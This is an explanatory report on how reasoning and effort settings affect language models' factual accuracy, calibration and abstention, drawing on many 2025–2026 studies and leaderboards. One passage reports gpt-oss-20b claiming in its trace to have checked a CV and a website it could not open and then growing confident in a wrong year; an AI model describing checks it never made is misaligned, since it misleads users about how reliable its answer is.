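Zeng and colleagues used the confidence scores to measure calibration, how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On competition mathematics, the average gap between the two was 57 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and 14 for R1. On SimpleQA, it was 52 points for V3 and 32 for R1. For the 32B models, the gap on SimpleQA stayed at 62 points.

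Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model's confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time and gives every answer 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone pick out the right answers. Zeng and colleagues measured this ability with AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.80 for V3 to 0.94 for R1. On SimpleQA, it barely changed, from 0.695 to 0.705.

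Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested whether a fresh reading of the trace could improve a model's confidence scores. The four reasoning models they studied, all from around the start of 2025, often gave wrong answers confidence scores above 85%. For three of the models, the researchers opened a new session, supplied the question, answer and trace, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

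In one case, the model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra. The correct answer was 1969. The model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, on the basis that the two men knew each other in the early 1960s. When asked to find flaws in that trace, it pointed out that the date was based on guesses about their biographies and lowered its confidence to 20%.

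Neutrally asking the models to reconsider made calibration slightly worse on average, but telling them to look for flaws improved it. The improvement was largest on SimpleQA, where the models were wrong most often and any extra scepticism would bring confidence closer to accuracy. On an easier test, the most sceptical prompt made calibration slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

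Mei and colleagues didn't let the models change their answers during the second reading, because models tend to waver between guesses when unsure. A lower score could warn a user that 1961 might be wrong or lead a program to withhold it, but the model could not replace it with 1969 in the experiment.

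## What longer thinking does to factual accuracy

Many reasoning models let the user set how much the model thinks before answering. Some have effort settings such as low, medium and high, others accept a limit on thinking tokens, and some can skip thinking altogether. Researchers can use these controls to ask the same model the same question with different amounts of thinking.

A little thinking improves factual accuracy much more than additional thinking does. When Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA, the model produced no reasoning tokens at its "minimal" setting and answered 20% of questions correctly. At low effort, it used around 480 tokens per question and its accuracy rose to 41%. Higher settings increased the amount of thinking roughly tenfold but added little accuracy, and the share of wrong answers rose by about 9 percentage points.

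### Switching thinking on

Zhao and colleagues compared six models with thinking off and with it on, mostly at a low setting. The table shows the results as percentages of all 800 SimpleQA questions. The last column is the percentage of questions that got neither a right nor a wrong answer.

| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Declined, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
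| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

GPT-5 is the only model that answered more questions with thinking and still got fewer wrong. When it gave an answer, it was right 45% of the time without thinking and 74% with it. This gain in factual accuracy fits what Calderon and colleagues found about recall.

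Gemini 2.5 Flash also got many more questions right, but only because it attempted more of them. About 30% of its answers were right without thinking, and 32% with it. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell by 42 percentage points, 35 of which came from declining to answer more often. The two Qwen3 models gave fewer wrong answers only because they declined more often. They may not have stored the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests.

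Thinking helped more on FRAMES, a test whose questions combine several facts. One question is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. Writing down the year first makes the album easier for a model to identify. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 15% to 65%, and both Qwen3 models roughly doubled theirs, to 17–18%. Part of GPT-5's gain came from answering more questions, since without thinking it had declined to answer 75% of them.

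The Claude figures are less reliable than the others because the two runs used different prompts. The prompt for the run with thinking on included an instruction, in capital letters, to use all the thinking tokens.

### Right answers that thinking spoils

Totals like these can hide that some answers went from wrong to right while others went from right to wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers to each TriviaQA question with thinking off and on. The paper reports the changes as shares of all questions. The last two columns of the table convert them into the share of wrong answers that thinking corrected and the share of right answers it made wrong.

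| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.7% → 31.6% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.8% → 46.1% | 20% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% → 56.4% | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1% → 62.8% | 26% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.2% → 65.1% | 26% | 10% |

With thinking, larger models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers and changed a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy still rose by fewer points, because they had fewer wrong answers to correct. At the 32B model's rates, thinking would stop improving accuracy once about 72% of the direct answers were right.

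Wang and colleagues use the term "thinking-induced hallucinations" for wrong answers to questions that the model answers correctly without thinking. In one example, a model correctly answered without thinking that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The reasoning traces for such errors often contained phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

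Some of these changes probably weren't caused by thinking, because the models sampled their tokens partly at random, so two direct answers to the same question can also differ. The repair and spoil rates are therefore both likely to be somewhat too high, while the overall gain in accuracy is more reliable.

Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide in advance which questions needed thinking, but using it did worse than always thinking. Whether thinking helps seems to depend on the particular reasoning trace as well as the question.

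The paper's remedy, MARGO, changes which answers reinforcement learning compares. DeepSeek's method for R1 scores each answer against other answers to the same question, all written with thinking. MARGO groups six answers written with thinking and two written without it. A judge model checks each one against the reference answer. Right answers get +1 and all others get −1, and correct formatting adds a tiny bonus.

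Suppose both direct answers are right and all six answers with thinking are wrong. A group of only the thinking answers would provide no training signal, because they all earn the same reward. In the mixed group, each thinking answer has an advantage of about −0.6 and each direct answer about 1.7, so training discourages the thinking traces that led to the wrong answers.

Across six sets of factual questions, training with MARGO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.6% to 29.6% and that of Qwen3-4B from 22.8% to 25.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training questions raised them to 27.9% and 23.3%. MARGO worked with training questions on which thinking clearly helped or clearly hurt, but the 4B model gained almost nothing from randomly chosen ones.

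These gains are modest. The reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a false answer, as does DeepSeek's rule for math problems.

### Effects of the training itself

Switching a model's thinking on or off doesn't change its weights. Comparing a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was trained from is a different test, because the training may have damaged or improved the model's recall. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, mostly made the second kind of comparison. They grouped 12 reasoning models by whether their developers had trained them on example traces, with reinforcement learning, or with both.

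| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA, before → after (% right) | TriviaQA, before → after (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Example traces only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
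| Example traces only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models trained both ways improved on both tests. The other eight all had lower average accuracy across the two tests, though a few improved slightly on one of them.

Yao and colleagues link the losses to two behaviors. In flaw repetition, a model tries seemingly new approaches but keeps following the same faulty idea. In a think–answer mismatch, the final answer doesn't follow from the model's reasoning. They also found that models trained in only one way were worse calibrated, and that their activations held less information about whether an answer was uncertain.

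The pattern is suggestive, but it isn't a firm rule about training. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, did as well on SimpleQA as the finished R1. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also cites work by Li and Ng in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucinations even after training on example traces. In addition, the "before" and "after" models for Qwen3-32B were the same model with thinking off and on, so that row doesn't show what training did to the weights.

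Yao and colleagues also measured only accuracy, although their paper's title mentions hallucination, so a model would not score higher for learning to decline questions.

### Thinking for longer

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues took 14 models that already had thinking turned on and made them think more. They tested the models on SimpleQA, along with 600 questions from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. No model could search or use other tools.

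Six of the models, including GPT-5 and o4-mini, have reasoning effort settings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers set budgets of between 256 and 4,096 thinking tokens. The other five were open models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families. When one of these was about to end its reasoning, the software added "Wait" to make it continue, up to 12 times.

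Most models received a prompt to answer only if they were sure and otherwise say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions with that instruction, so their prompts didn't mention abstaining.

Longer thinking barely changed accuracy for most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, gained 3–5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but nothing more at high. The Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their reasoning budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short. They gained nothing more when the budget doubled again to 2,048 tokens.

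The share of wrong answers changed much more. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio rose by over 15 points as its average trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The increase was 12 points for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The ratio fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

To explain these changes, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that a model answered wrongly at one level of thinking but not at the other. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort, and the other 5% were on questions it had answered correctly. Of the errors that disappeared with more thinking, 93.1% became abstentions for Grok-3 mini and 88.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

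Longer thinking did little to help either the models that got worse or the models that got better identify the right answer, and the two groups differed mainly in how readily they answered. That difference matters to users because asking gpt-oss-20b to think harder about an obscure fact will often produce a false answer where a shorter trace would have ended in "I don't know".

When Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to abstain for four of the models, accuracy on SimpleQA still did not improve steadily as the models thought longer, so the instruction doesn't explain why accuracy stayed flat. Without it, wrong answers became far more common at every thinking level and exceeded 90% for Qwen3-8B.

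### How a guess becomes an answer

In one case, gpt-oss-20b was asked when AAAI, an association of AI researchers, had recognized a particular person. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it wrote in its trace that the year was "maybe" 2005, then described checking the person's CV and a list on the association's website, neither of which it could open. It ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

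Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, in which a model invents details that support its first guess. They also found that final wrong answers on SimpleQA first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort but 17.2% of the way through at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. Models also repeated the wrong answers more often in the longer traces.

"Earlier" here means earlier as a share of the trace. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than before. The percentages show that the model did most of its extra writing after the wrong answer was already in its input.

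That is consistent with confirmation bias but doesn't establish it, because a longer trace has more room to repeat anything, right or wrong. The two sets of errors also come from different questions, since at low effort the model declined to answer many of the questions it later got wrong. A stronger test would be to remove the early guess from a long trace and check whether the model still became confident.

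More thinking can also produce a new error simply by giving the model enough time to settle on an answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the size of a bail bond set in 2006, it used up a 256-token budget while still planning how to recall the figure, and answered that it didn't know. With 512 tokens, it settled on a wrong figure.

### A limit on what a fixed model can supply

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why accuracy stays flat. Their argument applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and to any method that only runs a fixed model repeatedly and processes its output. Such methods include long reasoning traces, majority votes, and drafting and revising.

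Let *c* be the question, *A* the true answer and *R* the reply the method finally gives. Their theorem states that

*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; model | *c*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reply can't contain more information about the true answer than the trained model does. Training puts some information about the answer into the weights, the weights produce the text, and the text determines the reply. The steps after training can lose information about the answer but can't add any, because the method never consults anything outside the model.

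A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate. If *m* answers are possible and all are equally likely in advance, then

P(*R* ≠ *A* | *c*) ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; model | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*

For a birthday, *m* is 365, so in base 2, log *m* is about 8.5 and log 2 is 1. If the model has no information about the date, its error rate must be at least 1 − 1/8.5, or about 88%. The bound is loose, since random guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. If the weights contain the month but not the day, the month provides about 3.6 bits and the minimum falls to 46%, although the model would still have to guess the day.

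This formula counts an abstention as an error, so the theorem limits accuracy but doesn't directly predict how many false answers a model gives. That number depends on how often the model answers. A model that can answer at most 40% of questions correctly will get at least 20% of all questions wrong if it attempts 60% of them, and at least 50% wrong if it attempts 90%. The theorem doesn't explain why longer thinking makes some models answer more often.

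The theorem concerns what the weights contain rather than what the model can produce in one attempt, so it leaves plenty of room for recall to improve. Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited if the model has too little information about the answer, and compute-limited if it has enough but hasn't yet used it. The strongest models had encoded nearly all of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so the theorem's limit on accuracy for those facts is far above the models' actual accuracy.

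The theorem alone therefore can't explain why GPT-5 gained so little from high effort. A few hundred tokens may already be enough to recall most of the stored facts that thinking can reach. Davidson and colleagues also found that higher effort did not improve recall.

Search gives a model information that its weights lack. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without search on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require piecing together several obscure clues. In one, the model must name a 1980s animated film, identified through an article whose author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal. With search, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, increasing the model's reasoning tokens nearly 20-fold did not improve accuracy, and wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points.

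The contrast is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking about evidence, because a model that works longer with a search tool can also run more searches and read more documents.

### Invented terms

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, reported an apparently opposite result for gpt-oss-20b. They recombined parts of real terms and names to make up more than 62,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. In some prompts, they asked whether the thing existed. In others, they assumed it did and asked what it meant or when and where it originated.

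Any reply that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination. The table shows the rates for gpt-oss-20b on samples of the test.

| Question about | Invented terms, low → medium effort | Invented names, low → medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 4.1% → 2.4% | 4.7% → 3.9% |
| Meaning | 54.8% → 41.0% | 61.5% → 57.7% |
| Date | 55.0% → 30.5% | 56.2% → 38.0% |
| Place | 72.7% → 43.9% | 80.4% → 67.5% |

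More thinking lowered every rate, but the rates cover only the replies the model finished, and at medium effort it often ran out of tokens before answering. If it would have answered many of the unfinished questions wrongly, the true improvement is smaller.

The two studies' results can both be right. Zhao and colleagues asked about real facts and told gpt-oss-20b to answer only if sure. At low effort it often declined, as instructed, while longer thinking produced candidate answers that it then accepted as correct. Jung and Gonen used questions that invited the model to accept a false premise. At low effort it usually did, so longer thinking could prevent more errors. The studies also differed in the highest effort level they tested; Zhao and colleagues compared low with high.

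Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones on this test. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect of effort, because they compared models from different families, and an average across them shows little about how thinking affects any one model. Gemma 3 12B, one of the ordinary models, did worst of all when asked what invented terms meant, giving an answer 87% of the time.

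A reply can count as an abstention and still contain errors. The researchers read 64 such replies and found false information in 11. In one of the 11, Qwen3-8B correctly said it knew of no "Delta Air train crash", but then described a plane briefly grounded by a train derailment.

### Answers that are already in the input

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that don't require them to remember any facts. The input contains a small grid world, a chess position or the log of a computer terminal, and software works out the right answers. Errors come from misreading the input, losing track of changes, predicting wrongly or claiming to know what the input doesn't reveal.

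GPT-5.5's error rate on chess was 48.3% without thinking and 0.3% with it. The comparison favours thinking because answers without it were limited to 256 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a position. But a large gain also makes sense, since a model can calculate the consequences of a chess move.

On the grid worlds, thinking reduced the models' errors in reading what was visible but increased their errors in predicting what would happen next. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on these predictions rose from 20.1% to 25.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 19.7% to 24.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer reasoning trace gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states.

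For some questions about the terminal logs, the right answer is that the log doesn't settle the matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on these, and in every other category, when it thought for longer. GPT-5.5 did best on them at high effort, but did worse at low, medium and extra-high effort than with no thinking. So even within the same test, the effect of longer thinking on abstention varied.

### Why the studies disagree

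Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they measure. In Zhao and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, turning thinking on lowered accuracy from 3.8% to 3.3% but cut wrong answers from 77% to 30%. Measuring the accuracy of these replies, as Yao and colleagues did in their study, would show almost no effect, while counting the wrong answers would show that thinking removed more than half of them.

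The instructions matter for a similar reason. Zeng and colleagues asked for a "best guess", and the reasoning models they tested rarely declined to answer. Zhao and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only if it was sure, and with thinking on, it declined two-thirds of the questions. Perhaps thinking makes a model better at following whichever instruction it is given.

The benefit of longer thinking depends on the type of question. Writing down intermediate steps helps a model with questions that combine facts, and questioning the premise helps it with invented terms. A model has fewer ways to reason toward an isolated fact. Difficulty also matters. On TriviaQA, which is much easier than SimpleQA, thinking gave the Qwen3 models a steady gain of about 4 to 7 points.

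### Effort settings on current models

The models in these experiments are mostly from 2025 or early 2026. Artificial Analysis has published AA-Omniscience scores at several effort settings for Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader in factual knowledge. The table's last column is accuracy minus the net score, so rounding could shift it by about a point.

| Claude Fable 5.2 | Right | Net score (right minus wrong) | Wrong |
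|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Max | 79% | 67 | 12% |

Here more thinking led to slightly more right answers and no increase in wrong ones, unlike in most of the OpenAI models that Zhao and colleagues tested. All three settings are at the top of the range, so the table doesn't cover the step from no thinking to some.

Scores for slightly older models also barely changed between the top effort settings. In an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% at max effort and 66% at extra high. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. These one-point differences could easily be due to chance.

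Effort made more difference to Fable 5.1's general ability, at least over the full range of settings. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the model used 11 times as many output tokens at max effort as at low, and its score on the firm's general intelligence index rose from 58 to 66. But only one of those eight points came from the step from extra high to max, so results from the top settings alone are not good evidence that factual questions benefit less from thinking than other tasks do.

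Newer models have improved factual accuracy far more than the highest effort settings have. At max effort, Fable 5.2 scored 12 points higher than Fable 5.1, while raising Fable 5.2's effort from high to max added only two points. The question set changed in autumn 2026, so the comparison is rough.

A model can also think before answering and still reliably decline when it doesn't know the answer. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions they didn't get right, the lowest rates on the current leaderboard.

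Newer models do not always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy as saying that the model's system card gives "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test. The card omits the number of questions in the test.

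Scores on short questions are also a poor guide to accuracy in long conversations. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Each began a conversation of several turns, so early mistakes could carry over into later replies. Models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a judging system searched the web and read the sources, which is a stricter standard than matching a reference answer.

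The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best model in that test, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Without search, its rate was about twice as high, at around 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 38.2% even with search. Stronger models have since replaced both.

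## Whether computation without written reasoning gives the same gains

A reasoning trace gives a model words to read back and extra forward passes before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues separated these two effects on factual questions by replacing the words in a trace with meaningless ones. Well over half of the gain in single-answer accuracy from reasoning remained.

### Replacing the trace with "Let me think."

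The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched off and on. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks who makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book or who someone is married to. The models answered each question up to 100 times.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. The gain often grew with the number of attempts, so thinking seems to bring out answers that a model rarely produces without it, even when asked many times.

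Working through steps probably doesn't explain the gain, because about 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions ask for a single fact. The gain on the remaining questions was no larger, although there were too few of them to rule out a modest difference.

In their main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues kept Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode but replaced each reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the trace's original length, before the model answered. In a control run, the sentence appeared only once. This accounts for the possibility that a model might do better in thinking mode just because it had more training in it. The long version did consistently better, and since neither version contains any information about the question, the difference must come from the extra tokens.

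| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt | SimpleQA Verified (% right) | EntityQuestions (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated to full length | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The last row isn't quite comparable with the others because it comes from a later experiment that left out 25 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions. Depending on how the model did on those, its accuracy with ordinary thinking on the full sets was between 27.2% and 29.7% for SimpleQA Verified and between 54.7% and 58.6% for EntityQuestions. So the meaningless trace produced roughly 60–85% of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA Verified and at least 75% on EntityQuestions.

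The content of the reasoning mattered more over many attempts. On SimpleQA Verified, pass@k improved as the meaningless trace grew to about 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length did as well as real traces.

One example question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking off, the model answered 2019. With thinking on, it correctly answered 2018, although in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the long meaningless trace, but gave a wrong year with the single sentence. A one-year difference in one example could be luck, but it illustrates the pattern in the totals.

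These figures include only right answers, so they don't separate errors the model corrected from questions it would otherwise have declined. Zhao and colleagues found that thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash attempt many more questions while barely changing how often its attempts were right. A meaningless trace may have a similar effect. This is a weaker explanation for the gains over 100 attempts, because a model that sometimes declines still has many other chances to answer.

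The model also had no draft to check in any of these runs. The experiment shows that extra computation makes the model's first answer right more often, but it doesn't test whether the model can catch a wrong answer.

### What related facts add

Traces for simple factual questions tend to list candidate answers, plan searches and mention related facts, and they rarely contain a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help a model recall the answer, much as thinking of one word helps people recall associated words. They call this factual priming.

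To test it, they had another model extract the facts from each trace. They removed facts that repeated the question or linked it to either the right answer or the answer the model had given. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the question again with only this short list to read. As a control, it read meaningless text of about the same length instead.

The facts helped far more than the meaningless text, even with thinking off. With thinking on, a list of facts did as well on EntityQuestions as the full trace and used far fewer tokens. Removing every fact that mentioned the right answer weakened the effect, but the remaining facts still helped considerably.

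In one case, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With thinking off, it also named Birendra after reading that list with the tenth king's entry removed. After reading meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king instead. This example involves some counting as well as association, since a list of nine kings turns the question into who came next.

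The model has to supply these facts from memory, and some are false. The researchers checked every fact in the traces using Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. They called a trace clean if all its facts were true, and hallucinated if any were false.

| Share of traces ending in a right answer | Clean traces | Hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

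Hard questions could explain much of this gap, because a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the share of right answers after hallucinated traces against the share after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

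That suggests a real but much smaller effect. The slopes may still overstate it, because some of the shares are calculated from as few as ten traces, and random error in the clean-trace figures alone would flatten the line.

Choosing better traces raised accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy was 27.9% over all traces, 30.2% over those that mentioned any facts and 31.3% over those whose facts were all true. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. But identifying the true facts required a web search, so the final increase on each benchmark relied on outside evidence. A system that can search for the related facts could also search for the answer. The researchers suggest rewarding true intermediate facts during training instead, so that the model would not need search afterwards.

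### What a meaningless token can do

A row of dots or a repeated sentence can help because it gives the model more positions at which to compute. At every layer, a model keeps a separate set of activations for each token, and each set can draw on those of earlier tokens. Activations at a filler token placed after the question can therefore draw on the question, and the position that produces the answer can draw on the results. Filler placed before the question can't help in this way, because activations never draw on later tokens.

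Filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps that depend on one another. In a model with 60 layers, whatever layer 60 works out at one dot can't go back to layer 1 at the next, because the only thing that enters there is another dot. However many dots there are, no calculation can run through more than 60 layers in sequence. When a model reasons in writing and produces "1947", the result of all 60 layers enters layer 1 on the next pass, which can build on it.

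In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) describe this in terms of computational complexity. A model that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which suit highly parallel computation. Adding filler probably lets it solve more problems in that class, but it still can't solve any outside it. A long enough chain of thought lets it solve problems outside the class, such as working out whether a route exists between two points in a network.

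Researchers demonstrated the benefit of filler dots with a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because their first digits add up to 10, as do their second digits, and dropping the carry leaves 0. The model can add one pair of numbers at each dot, then check all the pairs at once for a third number that completes the sum.

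On lists of 12 items, a small model scored 66% without filler, close to guessing, and 100% with it. But it had to learn to use filler from examples with every pair written out in the chain of thought. When the researchers trained models on filler alone, accuracy stayed around 71%, no better than without it. Training on ordinary step-by-step solutions, where each step depends on the last, didn't teach the models to use filler either.

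This fits early results with commercial models. Pfau and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which filler did not improve Claude 2's or GPT-3.5's scores on common question-answering and mathematics tests. They expected filler to become useful if training included enough parallel problems.

### Filler and repetition in newer models

By late 2025, some models could benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Dots, placeholder Latin text, and stating the problem five times all worked about as well as the numbers. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was the earliest model in the study to show a measurable gain.

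Repeating the problem has an advantage over adding dots. A model processes the start of a problem before it has seen the end, but when it reads a second copy, the whole problem is already in its input.

Not every model benefits. The table shows results on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, using either filler that counts to 100 or the problem stated ten times.

| Model | Plain problem (% right) | With filler | With repetition |
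|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |

The models that did worst without filler gained little or nothing from it, and filler made Gemini 3 Pro much worse here. Too much filler also reduced the benefit. Opus 4.5 did best on arithmetic with 100 numbers as filler and scored three points lower with 1,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash similarly did worse on facts when "Let me think." was repeated too many times.

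In mathematics, filler helps much less than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems with up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, so filler closed only about 13% of the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on factual questions, the corresponding share was well over half. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ, but the difference makes sense. A mathematics problem often needs one result before the next step can begin, whereas recalling a single fact may depend more on following many associations at once, which extra positions make easier.

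### Combining facts without writing them down

Some questions require two facts in sequence, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A model that reasons in writing can note that he died at 86 and then look up element 86, radon. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps in its activations before it writes anything.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) tested this with invented facts, so that a model couldn't have memorised the combined answer. They trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on the facts one at a time. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the step between them, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had learned in pretraining.

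*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on combinations of real facts about elements, award winners, US states and people's ages at death. The combinations were unusual enough that a model was unlikely to have seen them, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two facts, without → with filler (% right) | Three facts, without → with filler (% right) |
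|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 → 60 | 18 → 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 → 31 | 5 → 7 |

GPT-4, an older model, got 9.7% of the two-fact questions right and 3.9% of the three-fact ones. On four-fact questions, every model was at or near chance. Newer models haven't always done better, as Opus 4 outscored Opus 4.5.

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its replies and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the software reporting it, which would inflate its scores. The unusual set-up could also have lowered them.

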